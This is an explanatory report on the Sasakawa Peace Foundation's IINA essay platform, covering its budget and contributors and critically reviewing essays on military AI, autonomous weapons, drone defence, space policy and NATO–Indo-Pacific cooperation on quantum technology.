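# The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's IINA platform and its writing on AI and emerging technology

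## What IINA is, who pays for it and who writes it

International Information Network Analysis (IINA) is a website that publishes short essays on international affairs and security in Japanese and English. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF), a private foundation in Tokyo, launched the Japanese site in 2018 and the English one in April 2019. Most of the essays concern regions and alliances, with topics such as India's oil imports, naval mines in a Taiwan conflict and the war in Iran. Fewer cover technology, including military AI, quantum cryptography, space systems, cyberattacks and disinformation.

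The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) dates from September 1986. Its starting capital came from the Nippon Foundation, a large Japanese grant-maker, and from Japan's motorboat racing industry, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. In 2015 it merged with the Ship & Ocean Foundation, and ocean policy has been one of its main fields since. Its *About Us* page lists the others as relations with the United States, the rest of Asia and Islamic countries, and training young Japanese for international careers. Investments provide most of SPF's income. Its *Overview* puts the endowment at 96.0 billion yen and a second pool of special assets at 121.4 billion yen at the end of March 2026.

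Atsushi Sunami, SPF's president, emphasizes this independence in SPF's *2025 Integrated Report* (2025), arguing that a think tank without sponsors can work freely and deserves more trust than most. The accounts in the same report show that investment income is the main source of programme money, but contributions and grants still made up 2.06 billion of the 6.84 billion yen in operating income in the 2024 fiscal year. Revenue from a race series pays for the foundation's scholarships. The accounts don't link any outside money to IINA, which SPF classes as a project it operates itself.

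The chief editor is Tsuneo Watanabe, a senior fellow at SPF. In his note to readers in SPF's *About International Information Network Analysis*, he writes that Japan needs timely analysis of world affairs if it is to contribute to peace abroad and so secure its own. He says IINA should offer "truly useful, unbiased information for policymakers and other experts" in a world full of "fake news". Although the site is intended for professionals, anyone can read it. SPF's announcement of the English edition, *International Information Network Analysis (IINA)* (2019), also promised commentary "from a Japanese perspective".

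The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF)'s accounts place IINA under the goal of stabilising the international community and strengthening the Japan–U.S. alliance, and it seems fair to read the essays as analysis written from that outlook. SPF says it chooses articles for their objectivity, accuracy, timeliness and relevance for Japan, but it does not describe any review by outside referees. Watanabe, who edits the site, also writes for it, including a paper on defence industry cooperation published in April 2025.

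The English site sorts its articles under twelve headings, all shown in SPF's *EU, NATO* list. Nine are regions, such as China, the Korean Peninsula and "EU, NATO". The other three are themes: "Cyber Domain, Military, Geopolitics"; "Global Issues, Regional Conflict, Peace Building"; and "Japan's Foreign & Security Policy". Technology has no heading of its own, so readers have to look for it under the others. A 2025 paper on quantum technology is under "EU, NATO" because it deals with NATO's partners, and one on defence technology is under "Australia, Pacific Islands".

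### What the site costs

SPF treats IINA as a numbered project with a budget for each Japanese fiscal year (April to March). *Information Provision of International Situation and Security Ⅱ* began in FY2019 and ran for three years, with ARCPHILIA Inc. as partner. The later project pages list no partner. SPF's entry for FY2021, the project's final year, lists Watanabe as the only member of staff. A five-year successor, *Information Provision of International Situation and Security Ⅲ* (*安全保障情勢等に係る情報発信Ⅲ*), followed immediately. A second fellow, Sanghoe Lee, had joined Watanabe by SPF's FY2025 entry, and the FY2026 entry also lists both.

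| Fiscal year | Project and year | Million yen |
|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | Project Ⅱ, first of three | 12.0 |
| FY2021 | Project Ⅱ, third of three | 17.0 |
| FY2022 | Project Ⅲ, first of five | 21.7 |
| FY2023 | Project Ⅲ, second of five | 27.3 |
| FY2024 | Project Ⅲ, third of five | 24.9 (actual cost) |
| FY2025 | Project Ⅲ, fourth of five | 28.0 |
| FY2026 | Project Ⅲ, fifth of five | 29.0 |

All the figures are budgets except FY2024's, which is actual spending, so that year's dip may only mean that the project came in under budget. The budget grew to about 2.4 times its starting size over the whole period. SPF gives no reason for the growth, though its description of the project widened over the same years. In FY2019 SPF promised little beyond research on "international and regional security and defense issues". The FY2022 outline added cyber, military affairs and geopolitics, and the current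 one also includes global challenges and peacekeeping, but none of the three mentions AI.

IINA's budgets are small by the foundation's standards. The FY2026 budget is roughly $190,000, at the rate of 150 yen to the dollar that SPF uses in its *2025 Integrated Report*. That is about 0.3% of the foundation's operating expenses for the year. In FY2024, a single SPF project on U.S.–China relations cost more than three times as much as IINA.

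The IINA budget does not cover everything that appears on the site. A separate project, on cooperation between European and Indo-Pacific powers in the U.S. alliance system, produced the policy papers that IINA ran in spring 2025. That project spent 19.6 million yen in FY2024 and had a budget of 25.0 million for FY2025. SPF's cyber security project, which cost 12.1 million yen in FY2024, has its own website and shares articles with IINA. Adding all three together would overstate IINA's cost, since at least the alliance project also pays for events, but IINA's own budget of 29 million yen probably understates the cost of the work behind the essays.

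The current project ends in March 2027, and SPF names no successor in its FY2026 entry. This is weak evidence that IINA will close, because the current project immediately followed the last one and the budget rose in each of the last two years for which SPF gives a figure.

### The contributors

SPF says IINA has a core of about ten regular contributors and also runs special articles by SPF staff and outside experts. The outside experts are mostly academics and former officials. In autumn 2026, for instance, SPF featured an essay on Latin America by Suguru Osawa, an associate professor at Aichi University, and one on Asian energy supplies by Masahide Takahashi, a guest research fellow at Sophia University's Institute of Islamic Area Studies. Takahashi has also written for IINA on French uranium, African gas and the Emirates, so he is clearly one of the regulars.

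IINA's central figure on technology is Jun Nagashima, a retired lieutenant general of the Japan Air Self-Defense Force who is now a senior research advisor at the Nakasone Peace Institute, another Japanese think tank. SPF's *Jun Nagashima* lists his fields as European security, defence innovation and the "new domains" of space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. He was born in Tokyo in 1960, graduated from the National Defense Academy and took a master's degree in European security at Tsukuba University. He was defence attaché in Belgium, where he was also liaison officer to NATO and the EU, and then logistics director at the Joint Staff Office. He also served as defence intelligence officer. In 2013 he became the first military officer to serve as a Cabinet Councillor, and from 2014 he also worked in the National Security Secretariat. He retired in August 2019, and his first English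 essay for IINA appeared nine months later.

His author page lists 24 English pieces from May 2020 to November 2025, and at least one more, on NATO and space, came out in September 2026. His subjects reflect his career. Ten of the 24 titles mention NATO and four mention space. Three pieces are about climate change, which he treats as a military problem. Only one title mentions artificial intelligence, that of an April 2025 essay on whether AI will change warfare.

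Other writers cover disinformation. Tomoko Nagasako, a research fellow at SPF, opened a Japanese series on the subject with *オーストラリアはディスインフォメーション(偽情報)にどう対処しているのか*, which describes how Australia deals with disinformation. The series grew out of a study group on disinformation in the Indo-Pacific that SPF had run since FY2021. Harumichi Yuasa, a professor at Meiji University's graduate school of governance studies, wrote the sixth volume, which begins with *ディスインフォメーション対策に関するインド太平洋地域の動向と特色(前編)*, a survey of countermeasures across the region.

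The 2025 policy papers were written by a much more international group, including a serving naval captain and several European and American analysts. SPF's own people also contributed. Watanabe wrote the last paper in the series, and Shinae Lee, an SPF research fellow, wrote the one on South Korea. Watanabe and Lee (2024), *Hudson Instituteとの共催イベント "Technology and Maritime Security Cooperation between NATO and the Indo-Pacific"を実施*, is their earlier report on a conference on technology and maritime security that SPF held in November 2024 with the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, under the same project.

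Nagashima, Nagasako and Yuasa all hold posts in policy research or public policy, and none in engineering or computer science, which is normal for a security website. Their expertise is in states and armed forces, so IINA's writing on technology is mostly about how both might use it.

### How often it publishes, and how much of it is about AI

IINA publishes far more often than "every two to three months", the frequency given in SPF's description of the site. Two ordinary essays and at least twelve policy papers appeared between 14 March and 4 April 2025. SPF's *National Security and Japan-U.S. Program* news list has nine IINA pieces between 8 August and 20 October 2025, and its *Regions* list has six for June 2026 alone.

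The sentence may be out of date, or it may describe how often each regular contributor writes. Nagashima's 24 pieces over five and a half years average one every 2.9 months. Ten people each writing every two to three months would produce between three and five articles a month, which is close to the pace of late 2025. The second reading is a guess from this arithmetic, but it would make the claim consistent with the record.

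Judging by titles, very little of this output is about AI. SPF's *List of Articles* has 14 English titles under the military heading between August 2021 and June 2026, and only one, that of Nagashima's April 2025 essay, mentions AI. The others deal with subjects such as submarines, naval mines, coast guard rules and radars for the Philippines. This sample is small, and it is incomplete because the "EU, NATO" list has at least two more pieces from those years with the military label. Adding the European list, Nagashima's author page, SPF's general list and the foundation's news lists for 2025 and 2026 brings the total to 77 different English titles between May 2020 and October 2026. Nagashima's essay is still the only one with AI in its title. Space appears in six titles and quantum technology in two.

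Titles are a crude measure because an essay on "the wars of the future", as Nagashima called one in December 2024, can discuss AI at length without mentioning it in the title. But the sample probably overstates technology's share of the English edition, since a third of the 77 titles are Nagashima's and he writes about technology more than most IINA authors do.

The English figures should not be applied to the Japanese edition. *How to use the translation function*, SPF's guide for readers of its cyber security website, states that "many" of the IINA articles there have an English version, linked at the end of the Japanese text. SPF does not give the proportion. English readers may miss the disinformation series, for example, because none of its six volumes is among the 77 titles.

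SPF also publishes writing on AI outside IINA. The last volume of the disinformation series dates from September 2023. Since then SPF's *Disinformation Portal*, on the cyber security website, has added a map of cases across the Indo-Pacific and eight Japanese newsletters covering April 2025 to January 2026. The most recent, SPF's *情報戦・認知戦ニュースレター* (2026), gives AI a prominent place. It summarises research on AI-generated memes that accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government spread after the United States seized Venezuela's president, and a test in which chatbots often failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora once the watermark was gone. It also has a feature on generative AI in Asian elections. IINA still publishes on disinformation, including an English essay in June 2026 on Chinese fake news sites aimed at Japan, but more of SPF's regular coverage of AI and disinformation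 appears in the Japanese newsletters than on IINA's English pages.

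## Essays on military AI and great-power technology competition

In "Will Artificial Intelligence Change Warfare?", which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation published on 2 April 2025, Jun Nagashima expects AI to make armed forces much faster and better informed. He wants Japan to build military AI that works with American systems and to keep pressing for international rules on its use.

### What Nagashima argues

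He begins with gunpowder, which changed mining as well as war. AI also has both civilian and military uses, since armies can adapt the image recognition in self-driving cars or the navigation software in commercial drones. China does this under a national policy called "Military-Civil Fusion". He writes that Washington and its NATO allies are hurrying to keep up with what NATO calls "emerging and disruptive technologies", new ones such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems that may change military power.

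The first gain he expects is in targeting. Drones and satellites find a target, AI turns their data into precise coordinates, and guided missiles strike sooner. He also expects AI to help commanders by sifting large amounts of information and presenting the result visually. He is especially hopeful about generative models that handle text, images and voice together. Combined with edge computing, which processes data on the device or on the battlefield instead of in a distant data centre, these models could analyse a battle as it happens and help soldiers survive.

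Nagashima warns that an enemy could use generative AI to spread false information and confuse command posts and units, and he suggests using AI to detect it early. He also worries that nobody can see how an AI system reaches a decision or say who is accountable for it. His remedy is "Responsible AI", meaning AI with clear accountability that people can constantly monitor and override. Biased algorithms or training data are another danger, because they could cause a wrong judgment that leads to the bombing of a civilian building or an escalation that neither side intended.

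Nagashima then discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Government experts discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts inhumane weapons. He expects deadlock there because states have not even agreed on a definition of LAWS. He sees more promise in the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to The Hague in February 2023. He does not mention the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024.

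His own proposal concerns interoperability, the ability of allied forces and their systems to operate together effectively. He has long been interested in the subject, and SPF's list of his work includes a November 2020 essay on NATO with the word in its title. He argues that if each country develops AI in its own way, allies may find that they cannot fight together. He points to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a group already coordinating on AI, and says Japan and the United States should do the same, with joint development and common strategy and doctrine. He also says Japan should work on rules at the UN and with the EU and Asian democracies, especially because he expects "America First" policies to leave a gap.

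### Can people monitor AI at the speed he wants?

Nagashima praises AI for its speed and calls for constant human monitoring, but does not discuss how far the two conflict. The lawyer Arimoto's survey of the international debate on military AI, *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介* (2025), explains the usual terms for human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", no person takes part.

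In planning and battle analysis, AI's speed conflicts little with human review, because a staff officer who gets a summary in one minute instead of an hour still has time to question it. Targeting is harder. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a proposed target properly, and an AI system proposes 60 targets an hour. The force can assign five officers, leave 48 targets unchecked, or cut each check to one minute. These numbers are invented, but the same limit applies to any force that insists on approving each strike. Once its checkers are fully occupied, faster AI adds nothing unless the force adds people or accepts worse checks.

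In December 2024 the Japan Institute of International Affairs, another Tokyo think tank, noted reports that Israel had in practice automated target recognition and parts of the attack in Gaza, and that critics questioned how much people were still involved. It warned that the spread of such systems could lead to more mistaken targeting and civilian harm. Four months later Nagashima cited Israel's targeting systems as "a good example" of what AI offers, but did not mention them again when he listed the dangers.

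People may be unable to approve each shot against a swarm of incoming drones, but they can still decide beforehand what a system may do. According to Arimoto, a 2023 report by the CCW expert group recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the time, area and scale of its use, and train its operators. Such limits would preserve much of the speed that Nagashima values, but they would not provide constant monitoring, and he would have to say where he would accept them instead.

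How well monitoring works also depends on who does it. Iwata (2026), in *ジェンダー視点から捉える軍事AI と意思決定・リーダーシップ*, a paper from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, asks whose experience is missing from the data and who can object to an AI recommendation. A junior officer who sees a mistake but cannot challenge it is a weak safeguard. The ministry issued guidelines for responsible AI in equipment research and development in June 2025, two months after Nagashima's essay.

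### Do lethal autonomous weapons already exist?

Nagashima thinks states have failed to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) partly because these weapons "are not equipment that actually exist". Earlier in the same essay, he reports that AI-powered attack drones are in use in Ukraine. Both statements can be true, because a drone can use AI without being a LAWS. For example, a soldier might pick out a tank and leave the software only to steer the drone through the last few hundred metres. A drone that flies to an area and picks a tank by itself is a LAWS, at least under the definition Nagashima quotes in his notes.

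He does not say which kind of drone he means. The article he cites for the claim about Ukraine and Israel is about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. He supports the claim that LAWS do not exist with only the full title of the CCW and a date in March 2023, so a reader cannot tell which document he relies on.

A ban would not take any weapons from armies if no such weapons exist. But if some drones in Ukraine qualify, it would take weapons from countries in the middle of a war, and inspectors would need a way to tell from the outside whether a person or the software chose the target. The scope of a ban also depends on how the weapons are defined. Japan's working definition, which Arimoto quotes, covers systems that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, so a machine that shoots down only unmanned drones would probably fall outside it.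 The CCW experts also discuss a wider class of autonomous weapons that need not be lethal.

Nagashima understates what the talks achieved. According to Arimoto, the CCW states approved guiding principles on LAWS in 2019, including that international humanitarian law applies in full and that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The 2023 report confirmed them, and 88 countries took part, including China and Russia. The talks have not produced binding law, which Arimoto attributes to the consensus rule, because it lets a few reluctant states block progress. This seems a better explanation than the claim that the weapons don't exist, since states do make rules about things that nobody has built yet.

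Nagashima does not mention the UN secretary-general's July 2024 call for a binding instrument by 2026. He also omits that in March 2023 Japan joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. That precedent would have helped his case, because his two recommendations, closer military ties with Washington and more work on international rules, had already gone together at least once.

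### What interoperable AI would require

An invented example illustrates why the main proposal matters. A Japanese drone and an American drone photograph the same ship near Okinawa. The Japanese software, trained mostly on civilian vessels, labels it a fishing boat with 70% confidence, while the American software, trained mostly on warships, labels it a naval supply ship with 65% confidence. Both labels arrive over a shared network, so the two forces are interoperable in the older sense of the word. But the commander has two conflicting labels and cannot simply pick the one with the higher percentage, because the two developers may have calculated confidence differently.

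To fix this, the allies would need common ship categories, a common set of test images, a rule that sends disagreements to a person, and agreement on what each label permits a crew to do. Better radios would not solve the problem. This is a good reason for Nagashima's insistence on shared doctrine as well as shared equipment. He does not consider the opposite risk, which is that if both drones ran the same model, both might mistake the fishing boat for a warship, with no disagreement to warn anyone.

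His historical evidence is Operation Allied Force, NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In a note he writes that a gap in offensive systems between the United States and other members left NATO unable to conduct joint operations. That claim is too strong, since Allied Force was itself a joint operation, though a very unequal one. The comparison applies to AI in one respect, because a rich ally may adopt the technology years before the others and leave them with minor roles.

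It carries over less well to the ship. The 1999 gap was mainly in equipment, and allies could narrow it by buying better weapons and communications. Two forces with equally advanced AI can still get different answers from it, and either developer can change those answers with a software update, so allies would have to test their systems together repeatedly. Nagashima's proposal would be stronger if it covered who should run these tests and who would pay for them.

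### The evidence behind the essay

Three of the 28 notes only explain terms. Of the other 25, nine cite newspapers, magazines or the trade press, eight cite governments, NATO or other official bodies, three cite think tanks, and two cite military journals. The last three cite an article from a society of international lawyers, a post on an EU discussion forum, and a Medium post by someone writing as "Averageguymedianow", which Nagashima uses to support the claim that AI may transform war.

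Only one of the 25 sources comes from Japan, a foreign ministry paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote two of the others, an article on future wars and a U.S. AI commission's report that warned of divisions between allies, so those two are less independent than they look.

Nagashima aims to summarise expectations and concerns and then recommend a response, and his sources are adequate for that. The essay covers what Western officials and commentators were saying about military AI in early 2025, and what a retired Japanese general made of it. But he has no original data, names no Japanese military AI system and draws no example from his own service. The essay therefore cannot show how much time AI saves in an attack, how often it errs, or whether Japanese and American systems are in fact incompatible, as its main recommendation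 assumes. Results from a joint exercise would be much better evidence on compatibility.

### Rivalry with China, and the wars of the future

Nagashima's December 2024 essay, *Is America Ready for the Wars of the Future?*, is also about the article on future wars that Schmidt wrote with Mark Milley, formerly the most senior officer in the U.S. armed forces. Schmidt and Milley argue that the United States must reorganise its forces, buy new equipment faster and train soldiers to use drones and AI weapons, or lose its military lead to authoritarian rivals.

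Nagashima largely agrees, but adds a caution from the futurist Roy Amara, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. "Amara's law" gives no dates, so a defence ministry deciding which weapons to buy could not use it to judge whether AI drones in 2024 were still overrated or already underrated. Nagashima says both that autonomous weapons will need "some time" to replace crewed ones and that new technologies are entering military equipment faster than expected. His advice to assess these technologies calmly and deploy them promptly would fit almost any outcome.

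Nagashima's evidence from Ukraine is also thin. He quotes a retired American general's surprise at how old-fashioned the fighting was, but the source dates from March 2022, the first full month of the invasion. He cites only Milley and Schmidt on the contest between Russian and Ukrainian drone technology, although theirs is the argument he is assessing.

IINA has also published work on the economic side of the rivalry. In 2021 it began running working papers from an SPF project on China strategy. One of them described the U.S.–Japan alliance as becoming a "Counter-China Alliance", according to SPF's *Publication of working papers for the SPF project* (2021). SPF's notice of a related seminar (2021) lists export controls on critical technologies among the project's topics, along with a paper by Mireya Solís of the Brookings Institution on a U.S.–Japan "digital alliance". The project's final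 proposals, by Kojima, Kamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Pragmatic and Effective Strategy Toward China*, include a call for governments to limit the costs of restricting technology transfers to China. Nagashima's essays make no comparable proposal.

Judging by its title, Koji Sakane's "The U.S.-China Struggle and Japan's Strategic Direction" belongs to the same debate. SPF's *English Newsletter* of February 2025 lists it among the foundation's essays but does not label it an IINA piece. Sakane is a director of the Global Peacebuilding Association of Japan.

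### Space and missile defence

Nagashima applied his idea of interoperability to a real programme in May 2025, in an essay on the "Golden Dome", President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. The plan would connect sensors and interceptors, many of them in space, through command networks that use AI. He wants Japan and the United States to review how well their space systems work together, and notes that they are already developing an interceptor for hypersonic missiles together. He also reports the main objection, which is cost, and cites an estimate that destroying missiles just after launch would take thousands of interceptors in low orbit.

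In October 2025 Nagashima was more worried about American staying power. *NASA's Decline*, the opening part of his essay on U.S. space policy, describes budget and staff cuts at NASA, the suspension of more than 40 programmes and the government's heavy reliance on Elon Musk's SpaceX. He fears that China, with its own space station and lunar programme, will benefit. He advises Japan to become more independent in space while deepening international cooperation.

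Nagashima's argument is weak at the start because he attributes the cuts to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending laws, while the article he cites is about the president's budget request, a separate document that Congress can reject. The partnership with Japan also looked healthy some months later. In *What Comes Next for U.S.-Japan Space Cooperation?*, a 2026 discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, one speaker called Japan "our anchor in space in the Indo-Pacific". Such remarks do not restore NASA's budget, but they are evidence against the idea that the cuts had shaken the alliance.

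IINA returned to the subject in June 2026 with *The Cambrian Explosion in Space*, which compares military competition in orbit to the evolution of predators and prey, with each new defence prompting a new means of attack. Its author expects the arms race to last for decades and does not assume American dominance.

### Drones over Europe and around Japan

In September 2025, about twenty drones entered Poland, another briefly entered Romania, and drone sightings in Denmark temporarily closed an airport. In a November 2025 essay, Nagashima draws lessons for Japan from these incidents. He argues that cheap drones can exhaust a defender who shoots them down with expensive missiles. He wants Japan to link the sensors, command systems and interceptors of its three armed services, and to build cheap, mass-produced defences, including "autonomous interception systems".

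That phrase is hard to reconcile with the April essay. Seven months after calling for constant human monitoring, Nagashima recommends autonomous interceptors without saying who would supervise them. The two positions may be compatible, since destroying an unmanned drone is much easier to justify than killing a person. But an interceptor can mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, and he should have said what would prevent that. His evidence that AI will speed up the assessment of drone swarms is also weak, since it includes a trade magazine's report on a product launch by the manufacturer Honeywell.

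Japan's situation differs from Poland's. Japan sent up fighters 23 times against presumed Chinese drones between March 2024 and April 2025, according to 9DASHLINE's *Grey-zone drones*, and none of the drones entered its territorial airspace. The drone flights test Japan's readiness and wear out its aircraft and crews, which supports Nagashima's point about cost. They are weaker evidence for a network built to stop mass attacks, for which the war in Ukraine is the better guide.

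The defence ministry has also studied that war. Its *New Ways of Warfare and Emerging Challenges* (2025) covers unmanned systems, complex air attacks and the use of data and AI, all of which Nagashima had written about. The ministry's *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026) adds a point he leaves out, that the Self-Defense Forces will inevitably shrink because there are fewer young people to recruit. A smaller force has more reason to use automated systems but fewer people to supervise them.

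The government has also gone beyond defence against drones. In December 2025 the cabinet approved SHIELD, a coastal defence programme that the European Values Center's *New Volume, Global Story* describes as a planned network of many fairly cheap drones in the air, on the sea and under water. Even so, the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Lessons for Japan from Russia's war in Ukraine* finds that Japan lacks clear numerical goals, whereas Taiwan aims to be able to produce 180,000 drones a year by 2028. Nagashima's essay also gives no number of interceptors and no budget, so it is hard to judge whether his plan is affordable.

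### Civilian AI governance

None of the 77 English titles mentions Japan's AI law, the safety of the most advanced AI models or the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on principles for AI. IINA may have covered these subjects in Japanese. The closest English material is Solís's paper on a digital alliance. IINA does cover civilian technology in other forms. For example, SPF introduces an August 2026 essay by Kiwako Tanaka of Toyo Eiwa University as part of her work on "omni-use" life sciences, which affect areas from farming to national security.

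Civilian rules matter to Nagashima's argument because he assumes that Japan and the United States share the values that common military AI would be based on. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* gives reasons to doubt that they agree on AI. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, encourages the development and use of AI and sets no penalties of its own. Both governments prefer sector-specific rules to one comprehensive law. But under its July 2025 AI plan, the United States seeks technological dominance and wants to export American standards to allies, while Japan wants countries with different values to be able to connect their rules.

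CSIS calls this Japanese aim "interoperability" too, but in Nagashima's essay the word means that allied weapons and command systems can work together. Japan could achieve that by adopting American models and standards wholesale, but it would then have less room to pursue the more pluralist approach it favours in civilian policy. Nagashima recommends both a closer alliance and Japanese leadership on international rules, but does not say which should take priority if Washington requires Japan to adopt American standards in exchange for sharing military AI.

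## Policy papers on allied technology and case studies of cyberattacks

In spring 2025 IINA ran a series of 13 numbered policy papers, "Cooperation between European and Indo-Pacific Powers in the US alliance system", on how NATO and its four Indo-Pacific partners (the IP4: Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand) can develop and produce defence technology together. Nagashima raised the problem of how allies would organise such work but did not solve it.

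### Thirteen proposals for NATO and the IP4

The Hudson Institute, which co-hosted SPF's November 2024 conference on the subject, also published the 13 proposals as a single report, *Moving the NATO-IP4 Partnership from Dialogue to Cooperation*. Hudson's web page for the report mentions SPF only as the employer of two of the authors. Liselotte Odgaard, who wrote the introduction, works at Hudson, as do two other authors, Bryan Clark and Kenneth Weinstein.

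The remaining authors include Benedetta Berti, who heads policy planning at NATO; Tsiporah Fried, an adviser to the French joint chiefs of staff; and academics in Tokyo, Sydney and Florence. Kåre Groes Christiansen, who runs the ship design company Odense Maritime Technology, proposes that the allies build military transport ships in automated shipyards, work that a company like his could profit from.

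Most of the authors assume that closer cooperation would be good and go straight to how to arrange it. Giulio Pugliese of the European University Institute is more cautious. In his paper on Italy and Japan, he writes that rivalry with Russia and China is only one of the forces behind joint arms production. His example is the fighter aircraft that Italy, Japan and Britain are developing together. It depends on American components, so American export rules affect the project although the United States has not joined it.

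AI is one technology among many in the series. Odgaard suggests that Japan and South Korea help develop AI-powered underwater vehicles to counter Russian and Chinese activity in the Arctic.

### From artillery shells to quantum computers

Masafumi Ishii, a former Japanese ambassador, wrote the twelfth paper, *Prospects of NATO-IP4 Cooperation in Quantum Technology* (2025). He begins by saying that Russia makes 250,000 artillery shells a month, while the United States aims to reach 100,000 a month by the end of 2025. He thinks that authoritarian governments can switch to a war economy faster because their citizens cannot object, and that democracies should respond by pooling their factories.

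The figures come from a CNN story of March 2024, so they were a year old when the paper appeared. They also compare Russia's actual output with an American target. A better comparison for Ishii's purpose is in the story's headline, which puts Russian output at three times that of the United States and Europe together. If so, the United States and Europe could not have closed the gap by pooling their existing output. They needed new production lines or new partners, and South Korea and Japan have the industry to help.

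None of this supports joint quantum research. Two factories that each make 10,000 shells a month make 20,000 together because the way to make a shell is well known, but nobody yet knows the best way to build a large, reliable quantum computer. Suppose Japan and a NATO country try different designs, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, even if they work separately. Cooperation helps if they share results, specialists or expensive equipment, but it could do harm if it pushed both towards the same design.

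Ishii also favours quantum technology because it threatens encryption and because NATO and Japan each have quantum programmes already. Those programmes make cooperation easier to start, but they do not make it more useful.

NATO foreign ministers approved a quantum strategy in November 2023, and Ishii wants Fujitsu, NTT and Hitachi to join the "transatlantic quantum community" that it set up. He also wants NATO to open DIANA, its network of more than 200 start-up accelerators and test centres, to Japan. The NATO Innovation Fund provides one billion euros over 15 years. Ishii rightly calls this small, since it averages about 67 million euros a year and quantum technology has to compete for it with AI, biotechnology, space and other fields.

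Japan's goals for 2030 are far bigger. A government panel wants the country to have ten million users of quantum technology, 50 trillion yen (about $324 billion) worth of goods and services made with its help, and start-ups valued at a billion dollars. Ishii expects the tougher international competition to strengthen the incentive to reach these goals. But they are poor measures of what he cares about, because Japan could meet all three and still have military communications that an enemy could read. If a carmaker used a quantum computer to plan its deliveries, the panel would have to decide whether to count all its cars toward the 50 trillion yen or only the savings. Ten million people, about 8% of the population, could use a quantum service through an app without knowing it.

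### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of today's encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. RSA, the best-known system of this kind, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. Ishii uses the term "Q-day" for the day when somebody has such a machine. A spy can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them after Q-day. If Q-day is 15 years away, for example, a message that must stay secret for 20 years is already at risk.

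Ishii overstates the threat in writing that countries with quantum computers "will be able to read everyone else's communications". Quantum computers are much faster only at certain problems. Systems in which both sides share one secret key, such as AES, lose some of their safety margin, but longer keys restore it. RSA can also be replaced. The U.S. standards agency, NIST, issued its first three standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures in August 2024. Ishii's paper, published almost eight months later, does not mention them. The new methods run on ordinary computers, so a defence ministry can adopt them without quantum equipment.

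These standards cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, and armed forces must still find and replace the old encryption in radios, satellites and weapons that stay in service for decades. The new methods may also have flaws. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the candidates in NIST's selection process.

But most of the remaining work is replacement and testing, which Japan and NATO could start without a joint research programme. An eavesdropper on a link between them needs to break only the weaker end, so a common timetable for changing the encryption at both ends would be a good first task for Ishii's proposed working group. Quantum sensors and navigation may well deserve joint research, but he would need to argue for them separately.

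### New institutions or small groups

Ishii wants this working group to plan future cooperation between NATO and Japan. It would include Japan's defence ministry and its economy ministry, which has traditionally stayed out of defence cooperation. The proposal would cost little and be easy to reverse.

His plan for export controls is much more ambitious. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Ishii thinks it is collapsing because Russia vetoes every addition to its lists, and he wants a new regime with NATO as its secretariat. He also wants NATO to buy specific items from arms producers outside its usual circle, and names Israel, Egypt, India, Brazil and South Africa among the candidates. Any country that joined would have to accept the new controls.

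Excluding Russia would end its veto, but Ishii does not say how the new regime would vote. NATO decides by consensus too, so if the regime copied NATO's rule, any one member could still block a decision. India and South Africa might also refuse to let a military alliance they have not joined administer their export rules. His aims of wider production and tighter control also conflict, because sensitive parts can leak from more places when more countries make them.

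The United States was already using a looser method. In September 2024, it imposed its own export controls on quantum computers and eased licensing for countries with equivalent rules. This method requires neither a secretariat nor Russia's consent, but it works only among governments that choose to match each other's controls.

Thomas Wilkins (2025) of the University of Sydney, writing in the same series, starts from the view that NATO and the IP4 have "little appetite" for a more formal organisation. He proposes a forum that would track projects and point out duplication without directing them. Small groups of willing countries would carry out the projects. His model is the second part of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. That part covers advanced technologies, including AI and quantum computing.

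Wilkins is more realistic than Ishii about what governments will accept, and he admits that disputes over money, intellectual property and American export rules would continue. But his evidence for AUKUS is weak. He calls it the "gold standard" based on tests with AI-controlled drone swarms and an agreement to test hypersonic vehicles, neither of which put equipment into service. He also gives his forum ten tasks, including setting common standards for the ethical use of autonomous weapons, which is a lot for a body without authority.

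Watanabe's proposal is the most modest. As Odgaard and colleagues summarise it, he wants to include Europe and the other IP4 countries in the kind of industrial agreement that Japan and the United States signed in 2024. Japan has its own reasons to want such agreements. Pajon (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, says a shrinking home market and rising development costs have weakened Japan's defence industry, which now needs joint projects and exports to survive.

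*Institutional cooperation between NATO and IP4* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), advises against new institutions and recommends flexible projects, much as Wilkins does. According to APLN, Ishii was a member of the working group, although members of such groups do not necessarily agree with every recommendation. Nakamura and Simón (2026) instead call for a more structured "NATO Plus" framework that would use NATO's standards and existing bodies.

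When NATO's secretary-general visited Japan in April 2025, an unnamed NATO official said that industrial talks with the IP4 would focus on common standards, according to The Diplomat's *With Rutte Visit, Japan and NATO Seek Next Level of Cooperation* (2025).

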